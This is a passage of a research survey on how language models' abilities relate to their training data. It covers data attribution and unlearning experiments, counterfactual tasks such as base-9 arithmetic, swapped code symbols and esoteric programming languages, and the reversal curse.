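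*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of attribution method may give an incomplete account, and that someone could pick the method whose results suit them.

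### Regions of the corpus

Averaging scores over thousands of similar documents should help if the scores for single documents are noisy. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* for OLMo3-7B, whose corpus, Dolma3, has about 1.26 billion distinct documents. They used automatic classifiers to sort the web pages and scanned documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, making 576 bins such as "Social Life, Q&A Forum". They took up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.68 million in all, and used TrackStar to score them against four multiple-choice tests.

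| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA (people's motives and reactions) | MMLU social sciences |
| STEM | ARC-Challenge (school science) | MMLU STEM |

For each test, averaging the scores within each bin gives a profile of the corpus. The profiles for ARC-Challenge and the two MMLU tests were similar, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86, and their support came mainly from documentation and academic writing. SocialIQA's profile had little in common with these, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.22 in the later version of the study, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. Its strongest formats were customer support, FAQs and Q&A forums. Literature and social life were positive topics for SocialIQA but negative for the other three tests.

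The group describes this as a difference between social and STEM reasoning, which fits the two reasoning tests. But a test of scientific reasoning had nearly the same profile as two tests of knowledge, so the profiles do not separate reasoning from knowledge in general. The contrast between facts and procedures may hold for calculations but not for a science exam, where a question can require both.

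One bin, literature in the customer-support format, has a disproportionate effect on these correlations. The group standardised the scores to give each profile a standard deviation of 1, and on this scale the bin reaches +16.0 for SocialIQA, −7.3 for MMLU social sciences and −5.8 for MMLU STEM. With 576 bins, a score of 16 means this bin alone accounts for about 44% of the variance in the SocialIQA profile. By a rough calculation from the published figures, leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests to about 0.35, still far below the correlations among the other three. SocialIQA therefore does differ from the other tests, but by less than the published correlations suggest.

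Two sampling choices also affect how to read the profiles. Taking equal numbers of documents from each bin gives rare kinds of text as much weight as common ones. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by their actual size, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from technical and tutorial text. They also left out the corpus's separate collections of code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia, about 13% of its documents, because the classifiers were designed for web pages. Ruis and colleagues had found that code, mathematics and arXiv were among the most influential sources for reasoning, so the STEM profiles probably leave out some of the most important supporting documents.

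### How large are the unlearning effects?

The group then tested whether the model's test performance depends on the high-scoring documents. They used unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents and is meant to preserve its performance on the rest. For each of the 24 topics, they made OLMo3-7B unlearn the 200 documents with the most influence on a test, and compared the drop in its score with the drop after it unlearned random documents from the same topic. They repeated this three times per topic.

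| Test | Score before unlearning | Extra drop, in points (median) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3 | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7 | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 75.2 | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4 | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The SocialIQA result is highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻⁵), but the extra drop is small, about one question in 60. Guessing among the test's three answers would score 33.3, and the model scores 47 points above that, so the extra drop removes about 3% of its advantage over guessing. On the other three tests, the influential documents did little or no more damage than the random ones, and on ARC-Challenge they did slightly less.

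SocialIQA also seems easy to damage. In a separate set of runs, the group unlearned documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Challenge. This lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 0.3 points on average and the SocialIQA score by 1.8. The comparison with random documents controls for some of this fragility, but documents that strongly influence another test would be a stricter control.

The size of the control sets is unclear. The June paper describes them as the same size as the targeted sets, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara*, an updated project page, lists 1,000 random documents and 200 influential ones. If the larger figure is right, the SocialIQA result is more impressive, because the model lost more from unlearning a fifth as many documents. But documents selected for the same test are likely to resemble each other, so unlearning them may push the weights further in one direction.

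The region may contribute more than a small effect suggests, because a topic in Dolma3 contains tens of millions of documents, and a model that unlearns 200 of them can still use what it learned from the others. Unlearning also differs from never having seen the documents, since it actively pushes the model away from them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that TrackStar can pick out relevant documents for SocialIQA, but it doesn't measure how much of the ability came from literature or any other topic. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), published by Ai2, the institute that developed OLMo, also cautions that the results don't mean that adding literature to a corpus will improve social reasoning.

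HCAI-Lab lists repeats of the unlearning test on two other open models, Comma 7B and DCLM 7B, but its main figures are only for OLMo 3. Until effect sizes for the other two are public, the finding is based on one model and one corpus. The whole analysis took about 37,000 hours of computing time on high-end graphics processors, which will limit how many groups try it.

### Predictions that match the corpus exactly

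Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, takes a simpler approach that needs no gradients. For any stretch of text in the corpus, Izzo counts what comes next each time it occurs:

p(next token | context) = count(context + next token) / count(context).

If a five-word phrase appears 200 times in the corpus and the word "mat" follows it 150 times, the probability of "mat" after that phrase is 0.75. A model that could represent any function would reach the lowest possible pre-training loss by reproducing these proportions exactly. The match between a model's predictions and these proportions therefore measures how closely the model behaves like a lookup table of its corpus.

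Izzo compared the Pythia models' predictions with their training corpus, using total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. For 20% of the test contexts, the distance was at most 0.0056, an almost perfect match. Larger models and longer training generally brought a closer match, but for many contexts the model and the corpus still differed greatly. Izzo sampled equally across contexts of different lengths and frequencies, whereas most contexts in ordinary text are long and occur only once, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to ordinary text.

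Chance differences between training runs explain only part of the mismatch. Izzo compared models of the same size that others had trained with different random starting weights and data orders. Among the larger models, the runs were closer to each other than to the corpus proportions, so they must depart from those proportions in some shared, systematic way. Some of this departure may be generalisation and some may be error, and the distance between the models and the corpus is not enough to tell the two apart.

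The results also contain one clear but modest sign of generalisation. Pythia's training program cuts the corpus into fixed windows, and the model predicts each token only from the text since the start of its window. The model matched the proportions for the whole corpus better than the proportions for phrases that begin a window, so it had apparently pooled what it learned about a phrase from every position.

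This method is more exact than influence functions, but it can detect much less. It can show that a model has reproduced the corpus's statistics for a particular string of words. It cannot detect that a JavaScript function helped a model answer a slope question in English, because the two have no context in common, and it gives no prediction for a context that the corpus lacks. Izzo points out that it also cannot account for in-context learning, since a model can continue a pattern in the prompt that was not in its training data. An exact match does not rule out a general ability either, since a model that can add will complete a sum from the corpus just as well as a model that has memorized it.

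### Where a skill comes from and where it works

Finding the documents that support an ability doesn't show how widely a model can apply it. Two people can learn to calculate slopes from the same textbook, yet only one may be able to use the method on a roof or a sales chart. Two models could likewise have the same influence ranking for an ability and differ in how widely they can apply it. If social reasoning in OLMo3-7B does depend on fiction and advice forums, the model might still apply it to a contract negotiation, or it might fail on questions that don't read like forum posts.

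The slope result comes closest to measuring how far a skill reaches, because it shows that the same documents support questions with different numbers. But Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so their rankings could not show where the skill stops working. Using attribution to plan further training has a similar limit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) favours that use but concedes that the examples that most influenced a model in the past may not be the best ones to train it on next.

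## Familiar tasks with the rules changed

Researchers can find where a skill stops working by taking a task that a model does well and changing a convention so that the reasoning stays the same but the usual answer becomes wrong. A model with a general procedure should do about as well as before, while one that depends on the usual convention should do worse, and its wrong answers should often be correct under the old rule.

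### A sum in base 9

In base 10, the left digit of a two-digit number counts tens. In base 9 it counts nines, and the only digits are 0 to 8. To add 27 and 35 in base 9:

- 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
- 2 + 3 + 1 is six. Write 6.

In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63. Converted to base 10, 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 35 is 3 × 9 + 5 = 32. They add up to 57, which is 6 × 9 + 3. A model that has memorised the base 10 sum, or that runs its usual addition routine, outputs 62 instead. The test sum has to involve carrying so that the two bases give different answers; 21 + 34, for example, is 55 in both.

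The kind of error also matters, because an answer of 62 suggests the model kept to the old rule, while 64 looks more like a slip in applying the new one. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, gives models examples of the new rule, and counts how often their answers would be right in ordinary arithmetic. Qwen2.5 32B partly adapted, but still gave ordinary-arithmetic answers more often than chance would explain. Weaker models kept giving them even after many examples.

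### Eleven tasks in two versions

The best-known study of this kind is by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?* They treat a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the set of conventions, and compare a model's accuracy on the same f under two different values of w. They wrote 11 tasks in a usual and a changed version and gave them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. These are some of the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

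| Task | Change | Usual (%) | Changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Directions rotated (average of three rotations) | 98.0 | 15.3 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule reversed | 100.0 | 61.0 |
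| Naming a note in a famous melody | Different key | 64.3 | 44.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 |

The drop in performance varies widely between tasks. GPT-4 kept most of its accuracy on logical deduction when the rules changed, but on the chess task its accuracy fell close to the 50% that guessing would score.

A model might fail because it misunderstood the instructions, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on which rule applies. For addition, they asked for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, the number after 28 is 30, but a model that ignores the new base answers 29. GPT-4 passed 90% of these checks in base 9, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of its drop in accuracy. Claude passed 47.5%, so its near-zero score on base-9 sums is weaker evidence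 about its reasoning.

A model that understands the base can still add correctly but write the result in the wrong notation. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), which tests arithmetic in base 7 and base 10, addresses this by stating the carry rule and the answer format in the prompt. In base 7, the model must write a sum of eleven as 14, and 11 counts as wrong.

Another objection is that the changed task may be harder in itself. Wu and colleagues concede this for melodies, since musicians often recall a tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. The objection is weaker for addition, which Wu and colleagues tested in several bases. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. The two bases are about equally hard, but only base 8 is common in computing. GPT-4 also did better in base 16, another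 computing standard, than in base 11. Difficulty does not explain this pattern, which fits the frequency effects described earlier.

The results are weaker evidence that GPT-4 was reciting stored answers. It got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, and there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far more than any corpus is likely to contain. As the numbers grew longer, accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, but a well-practised procedure would produce the same pattern and seems the better explanation. In this report's terms, GPT-4's addition was general across numbers but local to base 10.

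Sixteen worked sums in the prompt raised GPT-4's addition score from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9, and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8. Sixteen sums are too few to teach a model to add, so most of the ability must have been present already. Wu and colleagues stress instead that the gains were levelling off while a gap of about 11 points remained in base 9.

### How people do

People also make mistakes under unfamiliar rules, and a drop in a model's score means less if people's scores drop as much. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suggest that people can adapt to new conditions given enough time, even if they do worse in a hurry.

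Studies of letter-string analogies have tested people as well as models. In these puzzles, a solver might see that "a b c d" changes to "a b c e" and have to change "i j k l" in the same way. *Response* (2023), a critique of the claim that GPT-3 can reason by analogy, used an invented alphabet and made letters jump two places instead of one. It also tested people on the puzzles to confirm that the changed versions were fair. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) added comprehension checks, such as asking which letter follows a given one in the shuffled alphabet. People scored higher on average than GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

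*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) also found that people did better than GPT-4 on these puzzles. But when GPT-4 could write and run code to find each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet, it did about as well as people. This suggests that it mainly had trouble counting along an unfamiliar sequence, and could find the analogy once it had the positions. Changing a rule can make a task depend on a second skill that the model lacks, and the score then understates the skill the task was meant to test.

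### Newer models that reason at length

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses the addition prompt from Wu and colleagues, and its sample answers include workings for 66 + 50 in base 7. The models add the columns in base 7. In the left column, 6 + 5 is eleven, or one seven and four, so they write 4 and carry 1, which gives 146. In some of the workings, they also convert the numbers to base 10, add 48 and 35 to get 83, and convert the result back. This second method works in any base, and it lets a model solve an unfamiliar problem with base-10 addition, which it has practised heavily.

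Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of such models, reported in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave 11 models short programs in a simplified version of C, along with a full set of formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one version they swapped the meanings of common symbols, so that + meant "subtract" and < meant "greater than". In another they replaced the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is very rare in text.

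| Model | Usual symbols (%) | New symbols (%) | Swapped symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 82 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason step by step | 75 | 56 | 3 |

Swapping existing symbols did more damage than introducing new ones for every model here except Gemini. A typical program took up 142 tokens with the new symbols but only 81 with the swapped ones, the same as in the original. If tokenisation (how text is split into tokens) were the main problem, the new symbols would have done more harm. The models seem instead to have trouble setting aside a meaning they learned in training.

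Thimmaiah and colleagues also checked that the models could read the rules by asking them to match each rule to a plain English description, choosing from five options. Most were nearly always right, but the way the rules were written still affected the results. With a second notation that split each operation into smaller steps, QwQ's score on swapped symbols fell from 71% to 7%, while o3-mini's rose from 41% to 63%. The size of the gap for a given model can therefore depend heavily on how the instructions are written.

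For Gemini 2.5 Pro the gap had nearly closed on short programs, but it was still wide on harder ones. On machine-generated programs, typically about 800 lines long, its accuracy was 69% with the usual symbols and 26% with swapped ones. On programs translated from competition solutions, typically about 100 lines long, it scored 94% and 85%. The programs in the two sets typically ran for a similar number of steps, so the length and deep nesting of the generated code probably mattered more than the amount of computation. These are 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better.

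*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) found a similar pattern with facts. It compares models' accuracy on original database tables with their accuracy on versions that contradict familiar facts. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when it only had to look up an entry. When it had to combine tables or follow a longer chain of reasoning, the accuracy gap rose to 10 points and then to 19.

Small models' scores still drop sharply on much simpler material. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems whose rules contradicted what it had learned, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested open models built for coding and reasoning, which did especially badly when they had to override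 the familiar meanings of symbols.

### Programming languages with almost no training data

Rare programming languages provide a more practical test. The method for sorting a list is much the same in every language, but the notation differs, and some notations barely appear in training data. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, translated three sets of programming problems into Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages that had their first stable releases in 2024. They then compared models' scores in these languages with their scores on the same problems in seven better-known ones. This is how o3-mini did on the hardest set:

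| Language | Public GitHub repositories | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21.5 million | 88.9 |
| Java | 18.7 million | 86.4 |
| R | 981,000 | 80.1 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 69.1 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 84.0 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 73.2 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 52.1 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.2 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1.1 |

These scores do not follow the logarithmic line that fits trivia questions. Python has about 140 times as many repositories as Haskell, but o3-mini scored only 5 points lower on Haskell. Its score fell by 52 points from Racket to Gleam, although their repository counts differ much less. The counts are from July 2025, and o3-mini's training data ends in October 2023, so that data contained even less Gleam and MoonBit than the table suggests.

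The near-zero scores are not good evidence of poor reasoning, because the prompts contained only each problem's description and the first line of the function, and nobody could write correct Gleam without having seen its grammar. Most of the failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, up to 90% for o3-mini in Gleam. In the better-known languages, syntax errors typically made up less than 10% of failures, though the figure was about 30% in Java.

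A better test is how much the models improve when they can learn the language. Giagnorio and colleagues tried several methods, with these results for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on the hardest problems:

| Help given | Gleam (%) | MoonBit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Five similar solved problems in the prompt | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Relevant documentation in the prompt | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning on functions with descriptions | 3.0 | 10.9 |
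| Further pre-training of the base model | 12.5 | 25.9 |
| The same, with instruction-following added | 26.1 | 32.6 |

Without help, the same model solved 70.6% of these problems in Python and 33.0% in Racket. Prompting closed little of the gap, but further pre-training with instruction-following brought MoonBit up to the level of Racket. The extra pre-training used only 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit, far too few to teach a model to program from nothing, so most of the skill must have transferred from other languages. These models had seen huge amounts of other code, so the result doesn't show what a model that had never seen code could do.

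The last row of the table also shows how much a test score can understate what a model has learned. The base model trained on Gleam was poor at following instructions. The researchers took the difference in weights between the standard instruction-following version of Qwen and the original base model, and added it to the Gleam-trained model. Its score more than doubled without any more Gleam data, so it had evidently learned more of the language than its earlier score suggested.

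Similarity to a familiar language also seems to help. All the models did better in Lua than in R on the simpler HumanEval problems, although R has more repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest this is because Lua is more like Python. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested four obscure languages and found that documentation and a few examples let models write some correct code, though far less than in common languages. In Pyth, one of the four and a close relative of Python, examples raised the score from 16.7% to 30.8%.

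### Languages designed to be difficult

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five esoteric programming languages, which programmers invented as curiosities. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a strip of memory and change its contents. Befunge-98 lays a program out on a grid, Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs read like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions. All five can in principle express any program that Python can.

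The test has 80 problems in each language, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even when it could see its program's output and try again up to five times. No model solved any problem above the easiest level in these languages. The prompts included documentation for each language, unlike those in the first test of Gleam and MoonBit. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

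These languages are hard by design, so the result is difficult to interpret. A skilled programmer who had just read the manual would also struggle to write a sorting program in Brainfuck, and Sharma and Chopra compare the models' scores in these languages with the models' scores in Python, not with people's scores. Results from Gleam and MoonBit are better evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity because those languages work much like mainstream ones.

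Later results with tools were very different. The EsoLang-Bench project page reported in March 2026 that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached 13.8% in Brainfuck when it could use an interpreter, a program that runs the code. In June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported results for agents that could save files, run code as often as they liked and submit up to three solutions to each problem. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 99.7% across the other four languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

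The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it by hand, a technique called metaprogramming. On one problem, Opus first wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a working program of 24,500 characters. When the researchers banned generators, Opus's score in Brainfuck fell from 64 of 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. Generators in JavaScript worked about as well as those in Python. The agents succeeded largely by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, as a model does when it converts base-7 sums to base 10.

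GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems without generators, compared with 6% in the earlier test, so running and correcting its code helped a good deal on its own. No model had solved any Whitespace problems in the first test, but with the new tools GPT-5.4 solved all 80, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker agent, solved 81%. Sharma and Chopra had attributed the zero scores to a lack of training data and ruled out tokenisation. The later scores suggest that much of the difficulty came from typing invisible characters directly into a reply.

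Weaker agents benefited much less from the tools. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 32.5% and Haiku 24.7%. Written advice to use a generator barely helped them in Brainfuck or Befunge-98. A library of Python functions for building Brainfuck programs, with no solutions in it, raised the number of problems solved from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Haiku. The main obstacle for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini was building the tools that the strategy required, while Haiku couldn't do much with the tools even when it had them.

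## Facts learned in one form and asked for in another

Testers can change a task's rules to see how far a procedure extends. To test knowledge of a fact, they can keep the content and change only the form of the question, such as its wording or the order in which it mentions two things. Someone who knows that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. A language model that learned such a fact in training often can't answer the reversed question, largely because of which words it was trained to predict.

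### What the label rewards

Suppose the training text contains a sentence about an invented composer, "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Call the name A and the description B. The model predicts each token from the earlier ones only, so the loss on the sentence is roughly

L = −ln p(A) − ln p(B | A).

- The term −ln p(A) scores the name, which the model has to predict before it has seen anything about the music.
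- The term −ln p(B | A) scores the description, which the model predicts with the name in view. Training lowers this term by making B more probable after A.
- The question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" depends on p(A | B), the probability of the name given the description. The loss contains no such term, so training on this sentence gives no direct reward for getting it right.

The model's own probabilities may still imply the answer. If A is the name and B is the description, Bayes' rule gives p(A | B) = p(A) × p(B | A) / p(B). Suppose that 1,000 names are equally likely to open such a sentence, and that the model gives the description a probability of 0.9 after Hawthorne's name and 0.0001 after each of the others. Then p(A | B) is 0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.0001), or about 0.90. But a language model predicts the answer from the tokens in the question, without applying Bayes' rule to its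 own outputs, and training on the sentence has not adjusted its weights to predict the name from the title. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) calls the training signal directional for this reason.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, named this failure and measured it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented celebrities. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The group then asked about the facts in new wordings, with these results for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters:

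| Order in training | Correct in the same order (%) | Correct in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are more striking. When the group gave the models a description they had only seen after the name, the right name was no more probable than a random one in any of 12 fine-tuning runs. Larger models, a different model family and a dataset of 40,000 examples made no difference. The group also added 30 more celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, which might have taught the models that such facts can be reversed, but this didn't help either.

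The group also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This comparison is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained. A parent's name is also usually much rarer in text than the celebrity's, so the frequency effects described earlier could explain part of the gap.

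Berglund and colleagues describe results from two other groups that give better evidence about pre-training. Roger Grosse and colleagues used influence functions and found that training examples with two names in the same order as the query had far more influence than examples with the names reversed. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models they had trained from scratch completely failed to reverse facts.

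### Where the asymmetry comes from

*DiffER* (2026) points out that most explanations of the reversal curse are based on models that predict text from left to right, so the curse could come from a general weakness with relations or just from this way of training. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, found that the training objective has a large effect. GLM, which learns by filling in blanked-out stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

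Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, identified which part of the training objective lets a model answer reversed questions. They compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide words. In one, the model fills each gap using the text on both sides. In the other, a next-token model reads a copy of the sentence with gaps and then predicts the full sentence. Next-token training scored near zero on reversals, while the methods with gaps scored between 17% and 100% on three sets of invented facts. When the same methods never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets. Only the choice of hidden words had changed, so this is strong evidence that the model needs practice in predicting the name from the description.

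Even in the successful models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. The researchers take this as a sign that the models store the two directions as separate entries. They looked only for linear connections between the two, so a more complicated link is possible.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, give a different explanation. They trained ordinary next-token transformers from scratch on facts in which each entity was a single abstract symbol instead of a name. The models saw all the facts about one group of entities in both directions, and each fact about another group in only one. They reached a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 on the missing directions. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking, so always ranking it first would give 1 and always ranking it second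 would give 0.5. The scores are slightly inflated because Wang and Sun report the checkpoint that did best on the test, but the results still show that a transformer can learn reversal from next-token labels.

Wang and Sun suggest that the failure comes from how models represent names. A model reads names in its lower layers and produces them in its upper layers, and it may represent the same person differently in each. Names also share parts, so an update about Tom Smith can disturb what the model has stored about Tom Brown. This conjecture does not explain every result. One of Coda-Forno and colleagues' datasets also gave nearly all of its facts in both directions (39,800 of 40,000 sentences), yet next-token training still failed on the remaining 200. The two setups differ in the number of entities and in other respects, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

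### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to train the model to predict the missing word. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but the names intact. They argue that adding more text won't solve the problem, because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a few very common items and most of them rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

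*RECALL* (2025) describes how ordinary text can teach a model some facts in both directions. If a passage mentions Hawthorne, then *Abyssal Melodies*, then Hawthorne again, the model learns to predict his name after the title. Famous facts appear in many such passages, which probably hides the reversal curse in everyday use.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, add sentences that convey no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". To see why this might help, picture a very simple model as a table with a row for each possible answer and a column for each entity in the question. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the cell in Bob's row and Alice's column. The reversed question uses the cell in Alice's row and Bob's column, which I will call x here only as a mathematical unknown:

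| | Alice in the question | Bob in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer Alice | 0 | x |
| Answer Bob | 1 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that, in a one-layer transformer with fixed attention, gradient descent favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm that fits the training data. The nuclear norm is the sum of a table's singular values, and it tends to be small when the rows repeat the same pattern. Ma and colleagues use the 2025 result to prove that such a model fails on reversals when it trains only on facts in one direction, and succeeds when the training data also include the added sentences. In this simplified table, where x is the entry for the reverse fact, the norm is 1 + |x|. This is smallest when x is 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. The added sentences turn the two zeros on the diagonal into ones. The norm is then about 2.24 if x is 0 and 2 if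 x is 1, so the table with the smaller norm now includes the reverse fact.

Ma and colleagues' proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. In practice, the method raised a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model's score on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. A model can therefore reverse some facts without being trained on the reversed versions, but only after someone has arranged the data to encourage it.

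### One wording or many

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied wording, another aspect of form, by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half.

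When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. Most of their success was on birth dates, which came right after the name. Changing the biographies had a large effect:

| Biographies in pre-training | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7 |
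| Five wordings, fixed order | 41 |
| One wording, five different orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a shuffled order | 96.6 |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal states as it processed a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the whole preceding passage (this birth date, this city, this university) instead of to the person. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could read all six facts almost perfectly when the model had processed only the person's name.

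Varied text about some people also improved accuracy on others. When the researchers added another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people who still had only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The models had evidently learned to attach facts to names, and did so even for people with only one biography. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect, so the improvement depended on the form of the added text.

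Including the questions in pre-training also helped. Models that saw the biographies together with questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Training models to fill in masked words helped less here than it did for reversal. It worked for facts made of single or independent words, but mostly failed for names like "Bellevue, WA", where the model could predict each part from the other and ignore the person.

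These results may explain Calderon and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored nearly all the obscure facts in their test but often could not recall them. A fact that few pages mention usually appears in few wordings.

### Facts that no document states

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from information that a model saw in training but not in the prompt, without writing out the steps. Reversing a fact is a very simple case. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied a harder case in *Connecting the Dots*, where the conclusion depends on many separate training examples. Models' ability to do this also changes between checkpoints, as a later section discusses.

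In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with made-up labels. One example gave the distance from "City 50337", which was Paris, to Sydney as 16,900 km. A single distance only places the city somewhere on a large circle, but several distances together fix its location. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away so that no single example would reveal the answer, and the distances contained some random error.

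The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for picking one of the five at random. They also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. No training example had mentioned food or asked what the city was, so the models had connected the new label to what they knew about Paris.

Other tasks gave more mixed results. Models that had seen only the outcomes of a coin's flips could not reliably say whether it landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, but the probabilities they gave to the two options correctly identified the coin in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions could often write out a simple function such as x + 14, but struggled with more complex ones. When asked to combine two functions, they scored only slightly above the baseline.

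The models could also work backwards from a function's output to its input, although they had only predicted outputs. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because a function follows a rule, and the models had already learned to invert simple rules in pre-training. The earlier example is different because no rule leads from *Abyssal Melodies* to Uriah Hawthorne.

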